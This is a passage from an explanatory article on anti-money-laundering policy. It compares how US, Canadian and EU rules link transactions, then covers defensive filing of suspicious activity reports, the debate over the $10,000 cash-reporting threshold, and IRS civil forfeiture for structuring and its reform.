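A 24-hour window can cross the end of a business day. If a customer makes one deposit shortly before an American bank's 2 p.m. cutoff and another shortly after, the bank does not add them together because they fall on different business days. A Canadian institution can add them together unless its 24-hour window ends between them. Over a weekend, the American rule covers a longer period, because no 24-hour window can include deposits from both Friday night and Sunday.

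Canada also applies its rule to large virtual currency transactions, electronic transfers and casino payouts. Institutions add up each type separately, so $6,000 in cash and $6,000 in virtual currency do not make a reportable $12,000. Within one type, the beneficiary's total can exceed the threshold even when no sender's total does. If three relatives each send $4,000 abroad to the same person, each sender is below the threshold, but the recipient's total of $12,000 is above it.

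Even within the fixed window, a Canadian institution treats transactions as one only if the institution, an employee or a senior officer actually knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person, according to *24-Hour Rule*, a page on Canadian anti-money-laundering law. The condition dates back to at least 2007, when a FINTRAC guideline told individuals who had to file reports to add cash amounts together if they knew that the same person was behind them.

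### Linked transactions in the European Union

The European Union uses aggregation mainly to decide when a firm must check who its customer is. Firms must always carry out these checks, known as customer due diligence, on anyone in a business relationship with them, such as an account holder. For occasional customers, the duty begins only at certain amounts, according to the *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. The general threshold under Regulation 2024/1624 is €10,000, but it is lower for some activities, including €3,000 for cash transactions and €1,000 for most money transfers.

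A customer could avoid these checks by splitting a payment, so the regulation requires firms to combine "linked transactions". It defines them as two or more transactions over a specific period that have an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or share other relevant characteristics. The definition does not specify the length of the period or require the same person to be behind the transactions.

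The regulation left AMLA to work out the criteria. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), released for comment in February, would require firms to consider whether the same person made or received the payments. Firms would also have to consider whether customers are relatives or business partners, act in concert, belong to the same corporate group or use the same digital infrastructure, such as an internet address or a device. Payments toward the same purchase, such as installments or payments on the same invoice, may also be linked.

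Most firms would choose a short period that suits their business. Currency exchange offices, money transmitters and some crypto firms would have to consider a rolling month, because supervisors had found that these sectors carried higher risks and differed in how they identified linked transactions. They would also have to consider whether a customer had made three or more transactions within any 12 months, as a sign of a business relationship. A traveler who changes €100 three times a year could therefore face identity checks over a total of €300.

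AMLA wrote that meeting one of these criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for transactions to be linked. This helps with cases that the drafters did not foresee, such as a new way of spreading payments among many senders and recipients. But two exchange offices could reach different conclusions about the same pair of customers, although AMLA wrote the standard to make practice more uniform.

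On October 1, 2026, AMLA announced that it had finalized the standard and sent it to the European Commission, which has to adopt it. AMLA proposed that the standard apply six months after it enters into force, but from July 10, 2029, for football agents and professional clubs. The February draft had set July 10, 2027, as the general starting date.

### The same two payments under three rules

The table compares how the rules treat two cash payments to the same money transfer firm, each worth 70 percent of the local threshold. It assumes that the firm knows the facts in each row, that the two payments go to different recipients and that there are no other payments. The EU column follows the February draft.

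| Two payments by | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, at two branches on one day | Added together | Added together | Probably linked |
| One person, at noon on Tuesday and 9 a.m. on Wednesday | Separate | Added together if one 24-hour window covers both | Probably linked |
| One person, a week apart | Separate | Separate | Possibly linked |
| Two sisters, each with her own money, on one day | Separate | Separate | Possibly linked |

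The American and Canadian rules are more definite, which makes them easier to program and for an examiner to check. But a customer who knows when the window ends can wait until it has passed. The EU approach can link transactions over longer periods and across more people, but it requires firms to use judgment more often. In all three systems, a customer who divides the money between two competing firms will usually avoid having the amounts added together, because neither firm knows what the other has received.

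A mistake also causes the customer more trouble under the EU rules than under the American one. If a couple on holiday each change €2,000 at an exchange office, and the office decides the transactions are linked, it has to check their identities because the total exceeds €3,000. The clerk must decide while the couple are at the counter.

AMLA acknowledged that some firms would face extra costs but considered them proportionate. It had no figures to support this and relied on the judgment of supervisors and other officials, because it thought collecting data would burden firms too much. Accountancy Europe's *AMLA consultation* (2026), a response from a European accountants' association, predicted significant operational difficulties. It objected that AMLA had designed the standard mainly for financial firms that carry out transactions, not for professions that provide services.

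Like American banks, EU firms can have difficulty linking transactions when they have not recorded customers' names. A clerk may not recognize the same customer three weeks later. AMLA's draft does not require a firm to ask customers for information solely to find linked transactions, but the firm must use what it already has or should have. AMLA suggested that a firm's procedures for detecting linked transactions could include identifying and verifying the customer. A firm that follows this suggestion would check the identity of customers whose individual transactions are below the threshold before it knows whether their combined transactions require the check.

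## Suspicious activity reports, defensive filing and the dispute over the $10,000 threshold

An aggregation rule catches only the combinations of transactions its drafters described, so a customer who knows the rule can plan around it. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) depend instead on the bank's judgment. Congress authorized the Treasury to require them in 1992, and banks have filed them since 1996. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Critics argue that banks file many SARs mainly to protect themselves, and that the $10,000 threshold for CTRs is far too low.

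### Why the Treasury kept the cash reports

Takáts (2006) explained in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that the Treasury introduced SARs because launderers knew the CTR rule and broke up their deposits to avoid it. The Treasury deliberately left "suspicious" vague. Launderers who don't know exactly what triggers a report cannot plan around it, and banks have to keep learning how launderers work. FinCEN (2026) recounted in a proposed rule that the 1992 law also let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, including a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit.

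SARs, which rely on a bank's judgment, could have replaced many CTRs, but GAO found that the Treasury made only minimal changes to CTRs after it introduced SARs. Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to exempt some customers, and it did so in 1997 and 1998. The exemptions are narrow. A bank can exempt a company listed on a major stock exchange, but there are only about 6,000 of these, and nearly 11 million business customers appeared in the CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023. An unlisted gas station qualifies only if no more than half of its revenue comes from activities such as lottery sales and money transmission, and the bank has to review the exemption every year. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use exemptions because filing a CTR is cheaper and carries less risk of a compliance mistake.

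A fixed rule is also worth keeping alongside judgment. A CTR doesn't depend on a teller noticing anything odd, and it may name the person who carried the cash, who may not appear in the bank's other records. The CTR rule also makes some criminals easier to spot. Many officials told GAO that people who try to avoid a CTR behave in ways that lead banks to file SARs on them. Without the rule, a drug dealer could deposit $50,000 at once, and the bank might mistake it for an ordinary shop's revenue.

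### The bank's choice in Takáts's model

Defensive filing means filing reports of little value to avoid being penalized for failing to file one. According to the news brief *Fox tackles SAR proliferation*, William Fox, then director of FinCEN, called it his bureau's biggest challenge but did not blame the banks. In a paper published in 2011, Takáts used a mathematical model to show how defensive filing can make reports less informative.

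The model has a bank, a government and a single money transfer, which is either legitimate or money laundering. The bank first decides how much effort to put into monitoring. If it monitors successfully, it receives a high (suspicious) or low signal and decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transfer was laundering. If the bank reports an innocent customer, it pays only the cost of the report.

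Let α be the probability that a transfer is laundering before the bank looks at it, and δ the probability that the signal is correct. After a high signal, the probability of laundering is

β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ),

and after a low signal it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ).

Suppose that 1 percent of transfers are laundering and the signal is correct 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 transfers, 10 are laundering, and 9 of those give a high signal. But 99 of the 990 legitimate transfers also give a high signal. A transfer with a high signal therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being laundering, or 8.3 percent. For a low signal, the chance is 1 in 892, or about 0.1 percent.

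The bank gains from reporting whenever β × I × F is greater than c, where I is the probability that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer, F is the fine, and c is the cost of a report. The table uses invented values of 10 percent for I and $50 for c, and assumes the bank has already received its signals.

| Fine for a missed case | Fee per report | Transfers the bank reports | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reports that are laundering |
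|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | None | 0 | – |
| $100,000 | None | Those with a high signal | 108 | 8.3% |
| $1 million | None | All | 1,000 | 1% |
| $1 million | $100 | Those with a high signal | 108 | 8.3% |

With a $100,000 fine, the expected penalty for not reporting a low-signal transfer is about $11, so the bank doesn't spend $50 on a report. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is about $112, so the bank reports every transfer. Investigators then receive nine times as many reports and learn nothing from them, because picking a report at random is no better than picking a transfer at random.

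Takáts proposed two remedies. One is to lower the fines, though not to zero, because a bank that faces no fine has no reason to monitor its customers. The other is to charge banks a fee for each report. In the last row of the table, a $100 fee raises the total cost of a report to $150. That is more than the expected fine for a low-signal transfer, so the bank again reports only high-signal transfers. The fee also charges the bank for a harm it would otherwise ignore, since each weak report makes everyone else's reports less informative.

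The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government has more reason to investigate, so it is more likely to discover a missed case. A smaller fine then gives the bank the same incentive as before. Takáts therefore considered raising fines after the September 2001 attacks a natural reaction but a mistake. The fines Takáts mentions, against Riggs Bank, Arab Bank and AmSouth Bank, ranged from $24 million to $50 million. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties, in cases including one against TD Bank.

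The model leaves out some of what makes real SARs useful. A SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw, so investigators can often tell a strong report from a weak one. They can also search for a known suspect by name, so a million reports about other people do little to hide the relevant one. Dilution matters more when investigators read through reports to find new cases, as review teams do in 94 federal judicial districts, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026).

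### Whether more reports lead to more convictions

Takáts found American data that fit the model. In the decade before the paper, fines and reports rose while laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

*Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compares the number of suspicious transaction reports filed in each of 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with laundering convictions one to five years later. Countries with more reports tended to have more convictions, and convictions also tended to rise after a country's reports rose. But reports per person were increasing across Europe, by an average of almost 240 percent over the period. Once the researchers controlled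 for changes common to all the countries, the association became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant.

This is evidence against judging a system by how many reports it produces, but it doesn't show that the extra reports were worthless. The study did not count convictions for fraud or drug trafficking, which a report can help to secure. The countries also define a suspicious report differently.

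Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if the banks previously had too little incentive to report.

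A bank also has a commercial reason to report too little, since reporting a profitable customer may mean losing them. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) found that American banks under more pressure to profit adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. The paper also found more SARs in counties where banks faced more competition, earned less or were short of capital. A high number of SARs may therefore reflect more crime as well as more caution. Lower fines could reduce defensive filing at careful banks but give lax ones even less reason to report, and Takáts's remedies would need to account for both effects.

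### How often investigators open a CTR

Fines explain less about CTR filing, because the rule leaves banks little choice. The complaint about CTRs is that the rule itself requires too many. For its December 2024 study, GAO analyzed FinCEN's data on the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports. Sixty percent of the agencies responded.

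Law enforcement agencies had opened or downloaded about 9 million of the CTRs, or 5.4 percent, through FinCEN's online portal by the end of the period. Even for reports filed in 2014, which had been available for longer, the figure was only 7.6 percent. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting access through both the portal and those systems, GAO found that agencies had accessed less than 3 percent of the ten years' CTRs in fiscal year 2023.

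These figures measure use only roughly. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or find what they need in a page of search results without opening a report. A low access rate is also normal for a database that people search by name, because nobody knows in advance which names investigators will need. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this use of FinCEN's data to a phone book. It cites William Fox, who recalled asking what the FBI did with the data and hearing that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

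In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, and 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Yet 90 percent could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Three quarters said it was very important that CTRs gave them account information they could not get elsewhere. These answers are hard to reconcile completely, but an agency may value a convenient source that it could manage without. The agencies also don't pay for the reports, so they have little reason to say there are too many.

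### What a higher threshold would change

The $10,000 threshold of 1972 would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. GAO calculated that if the threshold had kept pace with inflation, banks and other institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs each year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut filings by 65 percent in fiscal year 2023, because so many reports concern amounts only slightly above $10,000.

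The savings depend on what a report costs. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to calculate an average of about $3.40 per CTR, but several banks and credit unions put it between $10 and $81, mostly because employees have to check the forms. With a $20,000 threshold, institutions would have filed about 13.6 million fewer CTRs in 2023. That would have saved about $46 million at $3.40 each and $1.1 billion at $81. Even the larger sum is small compared with the $59 billion institutions spend each year on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, according to an estimate cited by Anthony. Institutions would still have to add up each day's cash to know whether a total had passed the new threshold.

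A higher threshold could also reduce the number of SARs. Financial institutions filed over 500,000 structuring SARs in 2023 on transactions below the CTR threshold. Many banks and credit unions told GAO that some customers cancel or split a large transaction because they dislike giving personal information. If the threshold were $20,000, someone with $12,000 to deposit would have no reason to split it, because the deposit wouldn't trigger a CTR.

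GAO estimates that 76 percent of law enforcement agencies think a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent think a lower one would help. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations said that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what it was. Structuring cases depend on that knowledge, and people have had half a century to become familiar with the $10,000 figure.

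GAO's data offer some support for a solution based on the type of business rather than the amount. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed 3.4 percent of CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those for less, so the amount was a weak guide to which reports they accessed. The type of business made more difference, as agencies accessed nearly 10 percent of the recent CTRs filed by money transmitters and similar firms, but under 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. For CTRs that named a gas station, the figure was 1.5 percent.

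This suggests exempting more customers whose reports agencies rarely use, instead of raising the threshold for everyone. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce unused CTRs by either method after analyzing which reports agencies seldom open, and FinCEN agreed. IRS Criminal Investigation opposed a higher threshold, but its officials supported exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants. Launderers mix criminal cash with the takings of this kind of business, so a bank would still have to notice if an exempt restaurant's deposits suddenly doubled.

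### Tax investigations and the 11.7 percent

The most detailed figures on how the reports help come from IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. Of the investigations the division opened in fiscal year 2025, 66.8 percent had a main suspect who appeared in at least one CTR. In 46 percent, the suspect appeared in a CTR for less than $20,000, which would not have been filed under a $20,000 threshold.

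Such an association doesn't show that the CTR helped. Tax investigators often look into businesses that handle cash, and millions of these businesses appear in CTRs whether or not they cheat. The same suspect may also appear in larger CTRs or in SARs, so the agency would not necessarily lose 46 percent of its cases.

A better test is the share of investigations that began with a report, usually given as 11.7 percent. Anthony wrongly described this as the share that began with a SAR, and 9.2 percent as the share that began with a CTR. FinCEN and IRS Criminal Investigation both make clear that the 11.7 percent covers every kind of report under the Bank Secrecy Act, and that the 9.2 percent is a share of those investigations, not of all investigations.

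| Report that started the investigation | Share of investigations begun by a report | Share of all investigations opened |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 89.3% | 10.4% |
| CTR | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Report of a large cash payment to an ordinary business | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| All three | 100% | 11.7% |

The correction changes the totals too. Anthony assumed that the agency opened 2,631 investigations, the average of earlier years, and concluded that only around 275 originated from any report. But the percentages give 275 for SARs alone. The total for all reports would be about 308, including around 28 that began with a CTR. The CTR figure is close to the average of about 35 cases a year that GAO found for fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

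The corrected figures strengthen the case against CTRs as a source of new leads, since 21.5 million CTRs started perhaps 28 tax investigations. They provide little information about other agencies. According to FinCEN, the FBI linked 47.6 percent of its active investigations in a program against drug trafficking and organized crime to SARs or CTRs, but FinCEN did not report how many had started with one.

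Anthony argues that if reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. This would protect the privacy of the many people who appear in CTRs and never come under suspicion. But investigators need to know which bank to approach, and they may learn that from a CTR. In GAO's survey, 91 percent of agencies could have used bank records in place of CTRs, but only 51 percent could have done so with similar efficiency.

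### The dispute from October 2025 to November 2026

The government has so far done more to discourage unnecessary SARs than to reduce CTRs. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to four questions about SARs. They confirmed that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a report, and they addressed two habits that had developed from earlier advice.

In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks came to treat this as a duty to review a customer again after every SAR. FinCEN later said that no separate review is necessary if the bank's ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch such activity. It also confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file, and that if it does, a short statement will usually be enough.

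The second answer removes some of the extra work that encouraged banks to file when in doubt. But a bank that keeps no record has less to show an examiner who later asks why it didn't file. The answers did not change the law, so the penalty for missing a real case stayed the same.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to the rules for anti-money-laundering programs, replacing a proposal from 2024. The new proposal would distinguish flaws in the design of a bank's program from flaws in how the bank carries it out, and would let banks move resources from lower to higher risks. Examiners could not substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable assessment of its risks, and bank regulators would have to consult FinCEN about significant supervisory actions. In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success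 "by the volume of paperwork".

If banks came to trust these limits on examiners, they would have less reason to file defensively, much as they would under the lower fines that Takáts recommended. But the proposal did not raise the reporting thresholds. At a hearing in July, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the $10,000 threshold. She replied that the Treasury's most senior officials were discussing the thresholds for both CTRs and SARs (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

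PYMNTS reported that Bessent went further in September, saying the Treasury was working on threshold increases based on how long a bank has known the customer, to reduce the burden on community banks. This would suit the pensioner whose teller has known her for thirty years. It would be harder to apply when someone brings in cash for another person, because the carrier may not be a customer of the bank. The Treasury would have to decide whether the carrier's history or the account holder's sets the threshold.

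FinCEN's proposal of November 17, 2026, concerned the checks that banks make on the owners of corporate customers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers, as reported in Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Neither step affects the $10,000 threshold for cash.

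## Civil forfeiture of structured deposits and the 2019 reform

A customer who splits cash to stay below the Treasury's reporting threshold risks losing the money as well as going to prison. Federal law lets the government seize and keep any property involved in structuring. From 2005 to 2012, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 cases of suspected structuring, according to IRS data obtained by the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that represents property owners. In a third of these cases, the IRS alleged only structuring, according to the firm's analysis as reported by The Daily Signal.

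### A lawsuit against the money

Criminal forfeiture requires a conviction. In civil forfeiture the government proceeds against the property itself, often without charging the owner with anything, according to Reason's *Most civil forfeiture victims never see the inside of a courtroom* (2026). The case over the Sowers family's money, for example, had the title *United States v. $62,936.04 in U.S. Currency*, as reported in Reason's *Could the IRS Empty Your Bank Account?*

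The most detailed account of how the IRS used this power is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). An IRS agent swore to a statement of the evidence, and a judge issued a seizure warrant if the statement showed probable cause to believe someone had structured the money. Agents then seized the money, and the owner had to decide how to respond.

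An owner who filed a petition conceded the structuring and asked for some of the money back. The IRS then started from a penalty of 10 percent of the structured amount and adjusted it for the circumstances. An owner who filed a claim disputed the accusation, and federal prosecutors then had 90 days to bring a civil case, in which they had to show that the deposits had more likely than not been structured. An owner who did neither lost everything the agents had seized.

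Owners in civil cases generally have no right to a public defender, and a lawyer can cost more than the seized money. Only one of the 301 cases that TIGTA examined reached a court decision. The owner won because the government had missed the 90-day deadline.

The agencies also had a financial interest in these cases. State and local agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. By September 2015 the government had gained $57.5 million through forfeiture from civil structuring seizures made in the previous four fiscal years, and had approved $25.3 million of that for other agencies.

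### From deposit records to a seizure warrant

Most structuring cases began when teams of federal, state and local investigators searched the reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act. For 235 cases, TIGTA obtained the warrant application or a similar document setting out the evidence.

| Evidence in the document | Cases | Share of 235 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 209 | 89% |
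| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 203 | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on the same day | 151 | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees | 93 | 40% |
| Currency transaction reports (CTRs) on same-day transactions that together exceeded $10,000 | 87 | 37% |
| Some cash transactions above $10,000 | 68 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 6 | 3% |

Dates and amounts are only indirect evidence that a customer meant to evade a report. A bank employee could sometimes provide more evidence, for instance by recalling a customer who took back part of a deposit to bring it below $10,000. But in 68 cases the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which suggests avoiding reports was not always a concern. In 87 cases the bank had added up the day's transactions and filed a CTR anyway, usually without the customer realizing it.

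Some prosecutors' offices encouraged what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which the government identified a pattern, seized the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on to the next case.

### A restaurant, a distributor and a car dealer

In August 2013 the IRS emptied the bank account of Carole Hinders, who owned a Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The agency took nearly $33,000, according to Business Insider's *The IRS is taking people's cash and asking questions later*. Wilson explained in *Too Easy to Seize* (2015) that she went to the bank often because her restaurant accepted only cash. The government never charged her with a crime, and she eventually got her money back.

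Jeffrey, Richard and Mitchell Hirsch supplied candy and snacks to convenience stores on Long Island, and many of their customers paid in cash. The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* reports that the IRS seized their company's entire account, more than $446,000, and returned it after the brothers sued. Their case was less clear-cut than Hinders's, because their accountant had advised them to keep cash deposits under $10,000. Their lawyer argued in Procedurally Taxing's *IRS Seizure of Assets Using Anti-Structuring Laws* that they still lacked the intent the offence requires. That is possible, since someone can follow an accountant's advice without caring whether the bank files a report, but in the bank's records those deposits look the same as a launderer's.

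A car dealership in TIGTA's sample did worse than Hinders and the Hirsches, who had free lawyers and national publicity. The government suspected the dealership of structuring about $359,000, and its owner replied that depositing less than $10,000 was routine business practice. The IRS kept all of the roughly $262,000 it seized, and prosecutors agreed in the settlement not to bring charges. In another case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. The IRS seized $500,000 and gave back $450,000. TIGTA concluded that such outcomes seemed to depend less on the facts than on how much risk an owner would take in fighting the government.

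### The 2017 audit

TIGTA randomly sampled 301 of the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. The auditors could classify the money in 278 of the sampled cases. In 252 of those, or 91 percent, they found no evidence linking it to illegal activity other than the alleged structuring. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

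Some of those 231 owners may have owed tax, since hiding income is a common reason to avoid bank reports. But the auditors found signs of a civil tax examination in only five of the 301 cases, and the government had taken the money without establishing that any tax was due.

The Institute for Justice says most of these owners did nothing wrong, except perhaps break a reporting rule. IRS interview records suggest that many did break it. Of 229 owners with usable records, 141 knew the bank had to file some kind of form for amounts above $10,000 and admitted deliberately staying below that. Thirty-nine said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, and one of them hoped to "stay off the IRS's radar".

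Other owners had reasons unrelated to the government, such as insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle. TIGTA counted 54 owners with a reasonable explanation of this kind. In 43 of those cases, it found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

The IRS conducted 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, often on the same day. Agents waited until the end of the interview to tell 110 owners that their money had been seized, and they never told another 60. They advised only five owners of their rights, including the right to remain silent. An owner could therefore give agents the evidence of intent they lacked while believing that the conversation was routine.

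In at least 37 cases, the government appeared to offer not to prosecute in return for a settlement. TIGTA also described two cases in which agents seemed to coerce owners into signing away their money. One owner, who spoke limited English, alleged that officers searched his store with police dogs, blocked the exit and loudly told him to sign. The government returned all his money after the Institute for Justice took up his case.

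### The government's defence

TIGTA recommended that the IRS return the money in the 231 cases. Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that his agents had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). The IRS also had a practical reason to seize money before questioning its owner, because an owner who knew about the investigation could move the money.

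Cronan (2018) gave the fullest defence in *Testimony of John P. Cronan*, delivered to Congress when he was acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. He stressed that the intent requirement protects the innocent, because nobody commits a crime merely by depositing $9,000. On his account, the government must show a judge probable cause before it seizes anything, the same standard as for an arrest. If the case goes to court, the government must prove that a crime occurred and that the money is connected to it, even though civil forfeiture does not give the owner a criminal conviction.

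Cronan also gave figures from a review of past cases. In June 2016 the IRS began inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it passed 256 petitions to the Justice Department because those cases had gone through the courts. The department granted 41, returning $1.9 million, and denied 215, keeping $22.2 million. Some of the rejected petitioners had criminal convictions, had committed fraud, tax or drug offences, or had continued structuring after the forfeiture, so Hinders and the Hirsches were clearly not typical of everyone who lost money.

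These safeguards are weaker in practice than Cronan's account implies. The judge who signed the warrant saw a list of transactions but almost never the owner's explanation. The burden of proof matters only in a contested case, and hardly anyone took a case to judgment. The review of petitions did not make up for this, because the department's rules required reviewers to presume that each forfeiture was valid. An owner who had structured lawful money could ask only for leniency. Cronan did not give the number of denials for each reason, so his figures don't show how many of the 215 had committed another crime. The IRS, which decided the petitions in cases that had never gone to court, was more generous. It returned over $9.9 million to 174 owners, according to the Institute for Justice.

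### When the pattern becomes the offence

Investigators look for deposits just below $10,000 because they may lead to a more serious crime. In TIGTA's sample, only 47 of the 278 cases that the auditors could classify (17 percent) involved other illegal activity or an established tax violation. The deposits were a much better indicator of structuring than of other violations, since 62 percent of the interviewed owners admitted that they knew of the form and had stayed below the threshold.

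Because structuring is a crime in its own right, an agency could treat nearly all of these cases as successes. It had little incentive to trace the money's source, which takes longer than seizing an account and negotiating a settlement. This is unfair to the restaurant owner, and it can also help a real launderer, who might give up part of one account and avoid an investigation into the rest of the business.

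A mistaken seizure also does far more harm than a mistaken report, since a business whose account the IRS has emptied may be unable to pay its suppliers. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for a seizure. The reforms that began in 2014 generally required evidence of another crime, although this lets launderers who leave no other trace keep their money.

### The policies of 2014 and 2015

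In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless a senior official approved the seizure because of exceptional circumstances. The New York Times published an article about the seizures that month.

The Justice Department followed in March 2015, telling prosecutors not to seize structured money before filing criminal charges unless they had probable cause to link the money to other unlawful activity and a supervisor agreed. A U.S. Attorney or the head of the department's money laundering section could still approve a seizure for a compelling law enforcement reason. The government also had to file a case within 150 days or return the money in full.

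IRS investigations that led to civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. In the IRS's forfeiture database, which the Institute for Justice obtained after a seven-year legal fight, structuring fell from more than 25 percent of IRS seizures in 2012 to 0.5 percent in 2019.

Neither policy was binding law, and the IRS did not define "exceptional circumstances". TIGTA reviewed 28 investigations with seizures in fiscal year 2015 and judged the government's actions inconsistent with the new policy in five of them. In Connecticut, the government continued to pursue $68,382 belonging to David and Larry Vocatura. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice thought public anger over civil forfeiture had led prosecutors to threaten criminal penalties instead.

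### What the Taxpayer First Act requires

Congress wrote the IRS's policy into law in July 2019 with the *Taxpayer First Act*. Under the Act, the IRS may use civil forfeiture for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another criminal violation, such as tax evasion.

The IRS must also try to find everyone with an ownership interest and notify them within 30 days. A court can grant one 30-day extension if there is an imminent threat to national security or personal safety. An owner then has 30 days to request a hearing. If an owner does, the IRS must return the money unless a judge hears both sides and finds probable cause to believe that someone structured the money and that it has the required link to another crime. The judge must normally make this finding within 30 days of the request.

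Without extensions, an owner who requests a hearing should therefore have a decision within about 90 days of the seizure. The Institute for Justice (2019) reports that before the Act, owners waited months or even years to present their case to a judge. Delay now benefits the owner, but only if the owner requests a hearing.

The Act restricts only the IRS, so other agencies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, can still seek civil forfeiture of lawful money for structuring. The Justice Department's policy limits how far federal prosecutors will help those agencies, but the department can change that policy. The Act also does not change criminal forfeiture or the structuring offence. Ginsburg's business owner, who splits her deposits for fear of an audit, is safe from an IRS civil seizure if she pays her taxes, but the government could still take the money if a jury convicted her of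 structuring.

### Ayala's Mini Market and the proposals of 2026

A dispute in Arizona may show how far the Act protects owners when agencies work together. In February 2025, IRS and Homeland Security agents took about $460,000 in cash and checks from Mario Ayala's Glendale convenience store, which also cashed checks and transferred money, according to Reason's *The feds took $460,000 from this Arizona convenience store owner* (2026). The same day, agents searched 18 other Phoenix-area businesses that offered money services. The warrants for three of those businesses cited suspected structuring, but Ayala received only the first page of his warrant, which did not name a crime.

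The agents said a letter would arrive within 30 days, but none came. In October 2026, Ayala's lawyers at the Institute for Justice asked a federal court to order the return of his property. If the IRS seized the money under the civil forfeiture provision, it should have notified him within 30 days. The government might argue that the deadline did not apply because the agents were carrying out a search warrant or because Homeland Security took the money.

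The Supreme Court may separately limit how much the government can take for a minor offence. In July 2026 it agreed to hear an appeal over whether the forfeiture of an Alaska man's $95,000 plane over a six-pack of beer violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines (Schmad, *One six-pack of beer could significantly alter how the Constitution regulates law*, 2026). The ruling could affect people who structure lawful money, because the government can seek to forfeit the entire structured sum.

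Members of Congress from both parties want to go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act of 2026* (2026), or FAIR Act, would require "clear and convincing evidence" for civil forfeiture and a court order in every case. Courts could appoint a lawyer for an owner who cannot afford one, and the proceeds would go to the Treasury's general fund instead of to law enforcement agencies.

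The bill would also change the structuring law itself to protect innocent small business owners, according to *Walberg, Raskin Lead Bipartisan Effort to Curb Civil Asset Forfeiture Abuse* (Office of Rep. Tim Walberg, 2026). The law's ban on structuring would cover only money that did not come from a legitimate source, and owners would have a right to a prompt hearing whichever federal agency seized their money. But the separate ban on causing a bank to miss a required report would still cover lawful money, so purchases like Anzalone's three in one day could still be a crime.

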